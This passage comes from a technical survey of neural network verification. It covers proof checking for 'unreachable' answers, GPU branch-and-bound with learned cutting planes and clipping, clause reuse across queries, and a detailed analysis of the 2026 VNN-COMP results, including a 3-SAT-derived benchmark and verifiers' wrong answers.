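With a proof, anyone relying on an "unreachable" answer has to trust only the checker, not every floating-point calculation in the search. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Each proof combines Marabou's proofs of the individual clauses with CaDiCaL's proof that the clauses contradict each other. The checker, Carcara, uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but the proof assistant Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs.

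Carcara fully accepted 510 of the proofs for PICID's 568 "unreachable" answers in single-worker mode. It rejected one and found gaps in three, where PICID had detected numerical problems and left a step unproved. The remaining 54 checks did not finish within the time and memory limits. The paper's success rate of over 99% excludes these 54, which make up almost one in ten of the answers.

In one case, gaps in the proof were the only sign in PICID's output that its answer might be wrong. PICID answered "unreachable" for a query that Marabou correctly found reachable, and the gaps were at the cases that could have caused the error.

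Checking the proof would not catch a mistake in how Marabou simplifies the network and the query, because Marabou does this before it starts writing the proof. The proof also does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they are much less detailed. According to Isac and colleagues, the checker has to call a MILP solver repeatedly to fill in the missing steps. Anyone relying on such a proof therefore has to trust the MILP solver, which usually cannot certify its answers. Isac and colleagues expect NeuralSAT to be faster than PICID because its proofs are less detailed, but technical problems kept them from comparing the two.

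Proofs for verifiers based on linear bound propagation are harder because they must also justify the lines that replace each ReLU. Isac and colleagues plan to extend Marabou's proofs in this direction. Singh and colleagues (2025) instead describe a verifier's approximation rules in a special-purpose language and prove the rules sound once for all queries. This avoids a separate proof for each answer but does not show that the verifier calculated correctly in a particular run.

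## Branch-and-bound on GPUs and its use of learned conflicts

α,β-CROWN, the strongest rival of the hybrid solvers, searches over phases without a SAT solver. It keeps a list of open cases, each with its own partial phase pattern, and works through them in batches:

```
bound every neuron once, for the whole query
put the query on the list as a single open case

repeat until the list is empty:
    take a batch of open cases
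    split each case on one undecided neuron
    bound the output in all the new cases together
    drop the cases whose bounds rule out the output condition
    put the others back on the list
```

If the list becomes empty, the query is unreachable. If a case is still open when every neuron in it has a phase, the solver can construct a witness from it. α,β-CROWN shares its bounding library with NeuralSAT, and both used Filtered Smart Branching to choose neurons in the experiments below. Unlike NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN does not solve an LP after each decision, and its basic form does not learn conflicts.

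### A multiplier for each split

Fixing a neuron's phase replaces its triangle with a straight line (h = a or h = 0) and restricts the inputs to those that give the neuron this phase (a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0). An LP uses both the line and the restriction, but plain linear bound propagation uses only the line. NeuralSAT recovers some of the lost information by solving an LP, while α,β-CROWN uses β-CROWN, which adds the restriction to the bound with a multiplier.

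Suppose the solver splits the running example on the first neuron and looks at the case "h1 inactive". Then h1 is zero, and the upper line for the second neuron gives

```
y <= (x1 + x2)/3
```

which is 1 at x1 = 1, x2 = 2. But that input makes h1 active, so it does not belong to this case. Here a1 ≤ 0, so −a1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1 is zero or more. Adding a non-negative multiple of it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

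```
y <= (x1 + x2)/3 + m*(0.5*x1 - 0.5*x2 - 1)        for any m >= 0
```

With m = 2/3, x2 cancels and the bound falls to 0. An LP over the same constraints also gives 0, because choosing the best multiplier is equivalent to solving the LP's dual. The solver doesn't need the best value, since every m ≥ 0 gives a correct bound. α,β-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together, for all the cases in a batch at once. If no input fits a phase pattern, raising the multipliers lowers the bound without limit. These are the Farkas multipliers from which PICID derives its clauses.

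In the example, 0 is still above −0.25, so the case remains unresolved. The remaining weakness is that the solver still uses a2's maximum over the whole query, which is 2, although a2 cannot exceed −1 when h1 is inactive.

### Why batches and clause learning fit badly together

α,β-CROWN went through 142 million cases in a total of 115 seconds on lsnc, a benchmark of small control networks that verifiers usually solve by splitting the inputs. On large image classifiers, each case takes much longer to bound, and the hard queries need only about a thousand cases each.

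In CDCL, each new clause guides the next decision. In a batch of thousands of cases, many may fail for the same reason, but a clause learned from one comes too late to avoid processing the others. Backjumping is no longer useful either, as in NeuralSAT's parallel search. Conflict analysis follows a chain of reasons step by step, which suits a CPU, whereas a GPU is fast when it applies the same matrix operations to many cases.

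A branch-and-bound verifier that doesn't learn conflicts avoids these problems. Its cases are independent, so on an unreachable query it does the same work whatever order it processes them in. But because it shares nothing between cases, it may prove the same fact thousands of times in different parts of the tree.

One approach is to learn clauses in rounds, as NeuralSAT has done since 2024. Each clause is learned later than it would be if the solver learned after every conflict, but a round produces many clauses at once. The effect of the delay is unknown because no experiment has compared the two methods in an otherwise identical solver. Another approach is to turn each conflict into a linear inequality, so that the GPU can process it with the rest of the problem.

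### From a closed case to a cutting plane

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix et al., 2025) presents one such method, BICCOS, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. BICCOS uses the variables of the MILP encoding, where d is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

Suppose the solver has closed a case in which it had fixed the neurons in a set A as active and those in a set I as inactive. Take any full phase pattern and count how many of these neurons have the same phase as in the closed case. The count is the sum of d over A plus the sum of 1 − d over I. It equals |A| + |I| only if all of them match, and no witness can have such a pattern. For a witness, the count is therefore at most |A| + |I| − 1. Cancelling |I| on both sides gives the cut:

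```
(sum of d over A) - (sum of d over I) <= |A| - 1
```

In the running example, the impossible pattern "h1 inactive, h2 active" gives the constraint d2 − d1 ≤ 0. When d1 and d2 are whole numbers, this constraint is equivalent to the clause "h1 active or h2 inactive".

The difference appears in the relaxation, where d can be a fraction. A clause has no effect until all but one of its literals are false. Suppose two neurons each have an upper bound of 1 and cannot both be active, so d1 + d2 ≤ 1. The encoding contains h1 ≤ d1 and h2 ≤ d2, so h1 + h2 is at most 1, whereas the separate bounds allow 2. The solver gets this tighter bound before it splits on either neuron.

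An earlier technique, GCP-CROWN, added cuts to bound propagation by giving each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. It took its cuts from a MILP solver, CPLEX, running alongside the search. That works for small networks, but on the largest image classifiers CPLEX could not finish its first LP within 200 seconds, so it supplied no cuts. BICCOS needs no MILP solver. Zhou and colleagues also had to extend the bound computation, because the original version could not handle a cut that involves a neuron whose phase is already fixed. With the extension, all open cases share one list of cuts, even though different neurons are fixed in each.

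### Shortening the cuts

A cut that lists every split of the closed case is useless in the same search tree, just as a full-length clause is in a depth-first search. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut:

1. Score each split in the closed case by how much it improved the output bound.
2. Drop the splits that score in the lower half and have a multiplier of zero.
3. Compute the output bound again with only the remaining splits.
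4. If the bound still closes the case, form the cut from those splits.

Suppose the solver has closed the case "h1 active, h2 inactive" in the running example with all multipliers at zero. The split on h1 left the upper bound on y at 0.167, and the split on h2 lowered it to −0.5. BICCOS drops the split on h1 and checks "h2 inactive" alone. The new bound is −1, so the case still closes. The resulting cut, d2 ≥ 1, requires the second neuron to be active everywhere in the search.

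The check in step 3 is necessary because a proof can depend on a phase even if the phase's multiplier is zero. Here too, "h2 inactive" has a multiplier of zero, but the proof depends on it because this phase sets h2 to zero.

BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts, using an arithmetic form of the resolution rule. For example, it derives d1 ≤ 0 from d1 + d2 ≤ 1 and d1 − d2 ≤ 0, because adding the two inequalities gives 2·d1 ≤ 1 and d1 is a whole number.

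Planet's elastic filter also shortens conflicts, but it solves several LPs for each one, while BICCOS adds one round of bound propagation. In the experiments, BICCOS tried to shorten each cut only once, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search. These attempts took 3 to 20 seconds in total on a hard query.

Two changes to the search help the solver find cuts that involve few neurons. It explores the tree breadth-first, since cases near the root have few splits. Before the main search, it can also grow several small trees that split on different neurons. A cut from one tree can be useful in another even if it hasn't been shortened, just as a learned clause can be useful to a SAT solver after a restart. After five rounds, the solver keeps the cuts from all the trees but only the tree it has expanded most often.

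Zhou and colleagues argue that CDCL solvers are at a disadvantage because they cannot use their clauses to tighten bounds and, since they treat ReLUs as plain Boolean variables, cannot use the bounding method to shorten clauses. The first point holds for the hybrids described so far. The second is too strong, since Planet shortens its clauses with its LP and PICID extracts its clauses from Marabou's proofs. As future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest translating a CDCL solver's clauses into cuts.

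### What the learned cuts add

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on ten benchmarks with one H100 GPU. They reran the versions without learned cuts on the same machine, using the same rule for choosing neurons. The table gives the percentage of queries proved unreachable for six of the ten benchmarks. The two MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows marked "adversarial" are robustness queries on adversarially trained networks, with a 200-second limit per query.

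| Benchmark | No cuts | MILP cuts | Learned cuts | Learned cuts, several trees | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed training | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 (CIFAR-10) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
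| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Comparing "no cuts" with "learned cuts" nearly isolates the effect of learning. Learned cuts raised the share on all ten benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points, with only about 90 to 170 cuts per hard query. The comparison does not separate the effect of the cuts from that of the breadth-first order, and no run used unshortened cuts, so we can't tell how much the shortening contributes.

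MILP cuts were much better on oval22, where the MILP solver supplied more than 5,000 per query, but it supplied none on the two largest benchmarks. The automatic version can combine both kinds of cut, which explains its lead on the smaller networks.

The case for growing several trees is weak. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, growing several trees alone raised the share only from 52.0% to 52.5%, and it lowered the share on oval22 and CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues say that it improves the results significantly and cite a rise to 54.5% on the same CIFAR-10 network, but that figure is for the automatic version, which can also use MILP cuts.

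A cut should help mainly by reducing the number of cases. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the average fell from about 63,800 cases per hard query to 18,600 with cuts. On Tiny ImageNet it barely changed, from 907 to 903. On another CIFAR-10 network it rose from 1,566 to 26,609, perhaps because the average with cuts included harder queries that the version without cuts had failed to solve.

### Clip-and-Verify: tighter bounds without an LP

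The cuts tighten the output bound but leave the initial ranges of the hidden neurons unchanged. α,β-CROWN normally computes these ranges once, because recomputing them for every case takes too long.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the ranges with less computation. During the first round of bound propagation, the solver computes two linear expressions in the inputs for every neuron, an upper and a lower bound on its pre-activation a. Clip-and-Verify stores these expressions. When the solver later fixes a neuron as active, a must be at least zero, so the upper expression must be too. When it fixes the neuron as inactive, the lower expression must be at most zero. Each split therefore gives a linear constraint on the inputs without any new propagation.

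The simpler use of these constraints, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input limits. For each input, it sets all the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, and works out how far the remaining one can go. In the open case "h1 inactive" from above, the constraint is

```
-0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 1 <= 0
```

The most permissive value of x1 is 1, which gives x2 ≤ −1, and the most permissive value of x2 is −2, which gives x1 ≥ 0. Within these new limits, a2 = x1 + x2 − 1 is at most −1, so the second neuron is inactive and y is −1. This closes the case that β-CROWN had left open, without another split.

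After shrinking the limits, the solver only has to re-evaluate the stored expressions. Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per case for a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, compared with 10 seconds for a full round of bound propagation.

The new limits still allow some inputs that violate the constraint, such as x1 = 0, x2 = −1. Complete clipping avoids this loss by using the constraints directly when it bounds a neuron. It maximises or minimises the neuron's stored expression over the allowed inputs, subject to the constraints from the splits. This is a small LP. With a single constraint, its dual has only one unknown, the multiplier m. For a2 in the example, the dual is

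```
a2 <= (1 + m/2)*x1 + (1 - m/2)*x2 - 1 - m        for any m >= 0
```

The best m is either zero or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero. Here that value is 2, and the bound is again −1. In general, the solver computes these values for all inputs, sorts them and picks the best one, so it finds the exact optimum without an LP solver. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The result may fall short of the optimum, but it is still a valid bound.

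This replaces the LPs that tighten neuron bounds, which Planet solves once at the start and reluBaB solves after every split. It could also replace NeuralSAT's LP for the input limits. It is weaker than Planet's LPs, because those can adjust all the triangles at the same time, while Clip-and-Verify works with expressions fixed in advance, but it is much faster. Zhou and colleagues gave the same tightening task to Gurobi and stopped it after ten simplex iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round with a mean error of 0.0007, and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds with a mean error of 0.00085.

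When the solver splits inputs instead of ReLU phases, the constraints used for clipping come from the output. If the linear bound on the output rules out the output condition in part of a case's input region, clipping removes that part before the next split.

| Benchmark (input splitting) | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
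| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but on two of the three benchmarks the extra work per case took more time than it saved. It saved time overall on the hardest queries. For a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping found no answer in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

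In the tests with phase splitting, Zhou and colleagues ran clipping alone, learned cuts alone, and both together on the same hardware, so the two methods can be compared. The table gives the number of queries proved unreachable.

| Benchmark (phase splitting) | Neither | Learned cuts | Clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
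| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet give the best evidence on learning because no MILP cuts are involved. On these two benchmarks, clipping alone raised the number of solved queries from 254 to 266. Learned cuts added 5 queries without clipping and 9 with it. They had added 11 on the same benchmarks in the original BICCOS experiments, so their benefit varies noticeably between set-ups. Clipping and learned cuts combine well, probably because clipping improves the hidden neurons' bounds while the cuts carry information between cases.

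α,β-CROWN's developers still listed β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among its components in 2026, according to the tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues.

### Clauses that outlive their query

BICCOS discards its cuts when a query ends. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a way to keep clauses for later queries on the same network. A later query is a refinement of an earlier one if its allowed inputs and its accepted outputs are subsets of the earlier ones. Every clause learned for the earlier query then remains valid, and the proof takes two lines:

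- Suppose an input answers the stricter query with a combination of phases that the clause forbids.
- The same input, with the same phases, also answers the earlier query, which contradicts the clause.

A learned clause still holds when the condition on the output is tightened, but it may fail when the condition is loosened. In the running example, "h2 active" holds for y ≥ −0.25 and therefore for y ≥ 0. It fails for y ≥ −1, because the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 satisfies that condition with h2 inactive. The proof does not depend on how the solver found the clause, so it also covers the cuts of BICCOS.

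The implementation adds the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou's branch-and-bound search, but CaDiCaL makes no branching decisions. At the start of a query, CaDiCaL loads the clauses of all earlier queries that the new one refines. At each node of the search tree, Marabou first propagates bounds and then passes the current ReLU phases to CaDiCaL. If these phases contradict the stored clauses, Marabou prunes the node. Otherwise, CaDiCaL returns any further phases that the clauses imply, and Marabou uses them to tighten its bounds.

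The section on NeuralSAT gives the speed-ups on three tasks. These tasks differ in how often one query refines another:

- **Robustness radius.** The solver tries larger and smaller changes to an image in turn, and each query inherits clauses only from queries that allowed a larger change.
- **Splitting inputs.** In the spacecraft task, each half of a split input region inherits all the clauses learned so far. This task had the larger speed-up, and the solver finished all 491 queries, two more than without stored clauses.
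- **Explaining a classification.** In the traffic-sign task, clauses carry over when the solver has to fix more pixels after a failed attempt, but not when it frees more pixels after a successful one. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those, the version with stored clauses tended to reach small sets sooner after the first 20 seconds.

Since the stored clauses rarely took effect, part of the speed-up may come from the implementation also letting Marabou add and remove input and output constraints without encoding the network again for each query. No experiment measures this saving separately. The saving could matter in the spacecraft task, where the first attempts last only five seconds.

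The developers leave two improvements to future work: shortening the clauses, as BICCOS and PICID do, and using them to choose the next split.

The method should work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but so far it has been tested only in Marabou, which bounds its cases on a CPU. In α,β-CROWN, a separate SAT call for each case would probably be too slow on a benchmark like lsnc, where the verifier processes more than a million cases per second. On Tiny ImageNet, which has about 900 cases per hard query, the calls would take very little time.

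## The 2026 verification competition and its 3-SAT benchmark

In VNN-COMP, the organisers run every verifier themselves, on the same queries and on machines of equal cost, which avoids several weaknesses of the comparisons that developers publish about their own tools. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and at least half of the participants had voted for each benchmark. Most of the organisers also develop competing tools, but Ladner and colleagues published the scoring scripts and the result of every query, so anyone can check the ranking.

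### Rules and scoring

Each team chooses one of three types of rented server. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and one GPU each. The four highest-ranked tools all ran on the same type of GPU server. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which in 2026 were 20 seconds per query for the language classifiers of safeNLP, 100 seconds for the large image classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. Teams may tune their settings for each benchmark, but NeuralSAT's developers do not.

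A correct answer scores 10 points, no answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing helps a tool only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, with negative totals counted as zero. The final score is the sum of these percentages, with a maximum of 2,400. Because every benchmark has equal weight, one query adds up to 8.3 points to the final score on the smallest benchmark, which has 12 queries, but less than 0.1 on safeNLP, which has 1,080.

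The penalty discourages guessing but does not prevent it. SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and answers "unreachable" if the outputs it has seen stay clear of the output condition. Its developer acknowledges that this proves nothing. SobolBox still earned points for 204 "unreachable" answers, because the organisers mark such an answer as wrong only if another tool finds a valid witness. On one benchmark, two wrong answers cancelled the points for 19 right ones.

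### The leading tools

| Place | Tool | Score | Unreachable | Reachable | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines most of the methods described so far, but its developers mention no SAT solver or clause learning. It solved 3,108 queries, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. Bak's verifier nnenum, which has been in development for years, came eleventh.

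PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, pushes zonotopes through the network and splits inputs or ReLU phases where necessary. Zonotopes are sets with a simple, symmetric shape that a program can transform quickly. In 2025, PyRAT ran on the server without a GPU and came third behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, according to Kaulen and colleagues. By 2026, it had moved to a GPU machine.

NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. The competition reports list the same code version for it in both years. If that entry is right, the 2026 results compare a year-old program with updated rivals, and they are weak evidence of what the CDCL approach could achieve with another year of work.

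NeuralSAT finished 618.5 points behind α,β-CROWN, and 383 of those points come from four benchmarks on which it scored zero. It solved nothing on lsnc, the benchmark of small control networks, or on the benchmark of binary-weight traffic-sign classifiers, which are not ordinary ReLU networks. On the other two, penalties cancelled its points. The remaining 235.5 points are spread over 14 benchmarks, and the two tools tied at 100 on six more.

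### NeuralSAT against the leaders, benchmark by benchmark

In the following table, each cell gives the number of queries proved unreachable, then the number of witnesses found.

| Benchmark (queries) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 44 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 | 88 / 31 | 104 / 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 | 75 / 35 | 100 / 36 |
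| ReluSplitter (120) | 96 / 24 | 96 / 24 | 70 / 24 | 84 / 24 |
| Certified training (60) | 27 / 11 | 22 / 11 | 6 / 10 | 16 / 4 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading solvers. NeuralSAT proved unreachability for every unreachable query in it, taking 11 to 12 seconds on many of them, but failed to find witnesses for three reachable queries.

On the two sets of large image classifiers, NeuralSAT proved 204 queries unreachable and α,β-CROWN proved 266. Learned cuts can explain only a small part of this difference, because α,β-CROWN had already proved 254 without cuts or clipping in the Clip-and-Verify experiments, though under different conditions. The published running times suggest a simpler cause, which is that NeuralSAT takes longer on the steps before the search. On Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN often found a witness in just over a second where NeuralSAT needed about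 25. NeuralSAT also took about 20 seconds on some unreachable queries that α,β-CROWN settled in about a second, although these can have required hardly any search. If NeuralSAT uses a fifth of its 100 seconds on these early steps, it has less time left for the hard queries.

ReluSplitter should suit a solver that is good at choosing phases. It takes queries from older benchmarks and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation a always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active and needs no decision. But a network can also compute its output as

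```
h = 2 + max(0, a - 2) - max(0, 2 - a)
```

which equals a everywhere, and both of the new neurons are undecided. NeuralSAT proved 84 of the 96 unreachable queries, well ahead of PyRAT. ACT, a branch-and-bound tool that finished tenth overall, proved 90, and both leaders proved all 96. One of the two people behind the benchmark, ThanhVu Nguyen, also develops NeuralSAT, so it is unlikely that the choice of queries put his own tool at a disadvantage.

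The certified-training set is the hardest of the five. Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers trained for provable robustness and sorted their queries by how long α,β-CROWN took on each. Of the 60 queries he picked, α,β-CROWN had failed to solve 18, even with 1,000 seconds for each. This selection put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, but it still came first. NeuralSAT came third, ahead of PyRAT.

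### From a 3-SAT formula to a network

The SAT ReLU benchmark looks like the fairest test of a SAT-based verifier, because its queries encode SAT problems. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two outputs. Manino mainly wanted to catch bugs. He knows the correct answer to each query in advance, so a wrong answer can be detected without waiting for another tool's result.

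A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. The following construction fits this description. Take the formula

- c1: v1 or v2 or v3
- c2: not-v1 or not-v2 or v3

Each input x lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A negated literal has the value 1 − x. For each clause, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − the sum of the clause's literals). Two more neurons per variable serve to rule out fractions:

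```
k1 = max(0, 1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
k2 = max(0, 1 - (1 - x1) - (1 - x2) - x3)

p1 = max(0, x1)      q1 = max(0, 2*x1 - 1)
p2 = max(0, x2)      q2 = max(0, 2*x2 - 1)
p3 = max(0, x3)      q3 = max(0, 2*x3 - 1)

y1 = 1 - k1 - k2
y2 = (p1 - q1) + (p2 - q2) + (p3 - q3)
```

The query asks whether y1 can be at least 1 while y2 is at most 0.

If every input is 0 or 1, a clause neuron outputs 0 when at least one literal is true and 1 when none is, so y1 reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The difference p − q rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It is never negative, so y2 can be 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

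| x1, x2, x3 | y1 | y2 | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes, a satisfying assignment |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no, c1 is violated |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | no, c2 is violated |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | no, the inputs are fractions |

The largest possible network of this kind has 100 inputs, 500 clause neurons and 200 others. Only the q neurons, one per variable, need a decision. The p neurons are always active because their inputs are never negative, and the clause neurons are inactive because the output condition forces them to zero. If q1 is active, the condition on y2 forces x1 to be 1, and if q1 is inactive, x1 must be 0. Choosing the phase of q1 therefore amounts to choosing the truth value of v1.

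The linear constraints perform unit propagation, because once two literals of a clause are 0, its neuron can be inactive only if the third literal is 1. A conflict clause about the q neurons is also a learned clause of the original formula. A hybrid solver that takes the output condition into account can therefore take the same steps as a SAT solver, though with much more arithmetic.

If each clause has three different variables, the triangle relaxation is feasible whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so an "unreachable" answer always requires branching or additional cuts. With every input set to 0.5, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and all the clause neurons are inactive. The upper side of the triangle for q1 is h ≤ x1, so the relaxation lets q1 be 0.5, which cancels p1. The same holds for the other variables, so the relaxed y2 is zero.

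The smallest formula that shows this contains all eight possible clauses on three variables. Every assignment violates one of them, but the relaxation is still feasible. If the solver decides "q1 inactive" and then "q2 inactive", x1 and x2 are 0, so one clause forces x3 to be 1 and another forces it to be 0. The solver then learns "q1 active or q2 active". It has to refute the other three combinations of q1 and q2 in the same way. Plain branching also needs four cases, so clause learning doesn't reduce the number of cases on a formula this small.

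### What the SAT ReLU results show about clause learning

With a limit of about 100 seconds per query, four tools solved all 100: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable (of 50) | Satisfiable (of 50) | Wrong answers | Time per unsatisfiable formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | about 1 s |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | under 2 s |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3–9 s |
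| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10.5–11 s |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1–4 s |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | mostly under 1 s |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | about 4 s |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 | 2–81 s |

Clause learning is not necessary for these queries, since three of the four tools with perfect results are branch-and-bound verifiers. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons. It also proved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas, but missed a perfect result because it gave one wrong answer on a satisfiable formula.

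It is also doubtful that NeuralSAT used clause learning here. The 2025 version tries a MILP solver first on small fully connected networks, and SAT ReLU consists of such networks. The running times support this suspicion, since they hardly vary with formula size and are close to NeuralSAT's times on easy ACAS Xu queries. NeuralSAT probably spends most of the 11 seconds on a fixed routine, such as the search for a witness, that runs before any proof attempt.

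The formulas are easy by the standards of SAT solving, since a modern solver settles a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables in a fraction of a second. Clause learning is also less effective on random formulas, which lack the recurring small contradictions found in practical problems such as circuit verification. On unsatisfiable random formulas, solvers that carefully examine each possible branch before taking it have often beaten clause-learning solvers.

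The benchmark separates tools that search well from tools that don't. With few exceptions, PyRAT either finished within a few seconds or didn't finish at all, possibly because it often splits inputs instead of phases on small networks. Halving the range of x1 leaves the values between 0 and 0.5, which still include many fractions. Bounds that run only forwards through the network cannot show that x1 must be 0, so the tool has to split this range again before it can close the case. Fixing the phase of q1 determines x1 immediately if the solver also uses the output condition. nnenum proved only three formulas. It follows sets of inputs through the network and splits a set whenever a neuron is active for some inputs in it and inactive for others.

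A test of clause learning would need larger, more structured formulas. It would also need to compare NeuralSAT with and without its learned clauses, with the MILP step switched off in both cases.

### Answers that rounding can decide

SuperSimple's results in the table look odd. Konstantin Kaulen wrote this tool as a baseline. It runs an attack program, then computes bounds by linear bound propagation, and never branches. With the construction above, it should not be able to prove a formula unsatisfiable when every clause has three different variables. Yet it correctly answered "unreachable" 31 times, including on several formulas that PyRAT could not solve.

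Rounding could explain this. The query requires the output y1 to be at least 1, but y1 can never exceed 1, so a satisfiable formula meets the condition only at exactly 1. The relaxation's upper bound on y1 is also exactly 1. If rounding lowers that bound to 0.9999999, a tool that doesn't allow for rounding error will conclude that the condition can't be met, for any formula. That conclusion is wrong when the formula is satisfiable, and all 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on satisfiable formulas. If so, many of its 31 right answers were luck. This is only a guess, since the actual networks may differ from the construction above and some of the 14 errors may be invalid witnesses.

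### NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers

NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench. On safeNLP, it earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 to penalties. On SoundnessBench, it earned 270 points and lost 1,200, though two wrong answers would have been enough to cancel the 270. It therefore scored zero on both benchmarks.

If NeuralSAT had left all 94 queries unanswered, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 50.9 on SoundnessBench. Its total would have been about 1,865.6, which would have put it in third place, ahead of PyRAT. The errors did not keep it from second place, because Vibecheck scored more than 400 points above even that total.

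SoundnessBench is designed to expose false proofs. On most benchmarks, a wrong "unreachable" answer goes unnoticed if no tool finds a witness. Zhou et al. (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to contain witnesses that the usual attack programs miss, and used them to find bugs in leading verifiers. (This is a different Zhou from the first author of BICCOS.) On the 60 queries in the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found 45 witnesses, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7.

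The organisers give the same penalty for two different errors. One is to answer "unreachable" when a witness exists, which means that the supposed proof is wrong. The other is to answer "reachable" without supplying a valid witness, even though the answer itself may be correct. The verifier Agate collected 955 penalties, and its developer attributes at least some of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out witnesses.

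Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were wrong "unreachable" answers and how many were rejected witnesses. The eight on SoundnessBench could be either, because another tool found a valid witness for each of those queries. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer must have been a rejected witness, because no tool gave an accepted answer to that query, and the organisers could not have marked "unreachable" as wrong without a valid witness. α,β-CROWN lost 17 points on SoundnessBench for this error.

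There is some reason to suspect that the safeNLP penalties came from rejected witnesses rather than false proofs. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 with the same listed code and the same 150-point penalty, and the organisers have since tightened the check on witnesses. nnenum also received 54 penalties on this benchmark. This evidence is not conclusive. The distinction matters to users because a false proof on a safety query is dangerous, whereas a slightly inaccurate witness still points to a real or nearly real violation.

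### How the organisers check a witness

Until 2025, a witness could violate a query's limits by a small fixed tolerance, which led to contradictions. In the running example, "y is at least −0.49999" is unreachable, but a tool could return the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, which misses the target by only 0.00001. With a tolerance, this input counts as a witness, so the organisers could penalise another tool for correctly proving that no witness exists.

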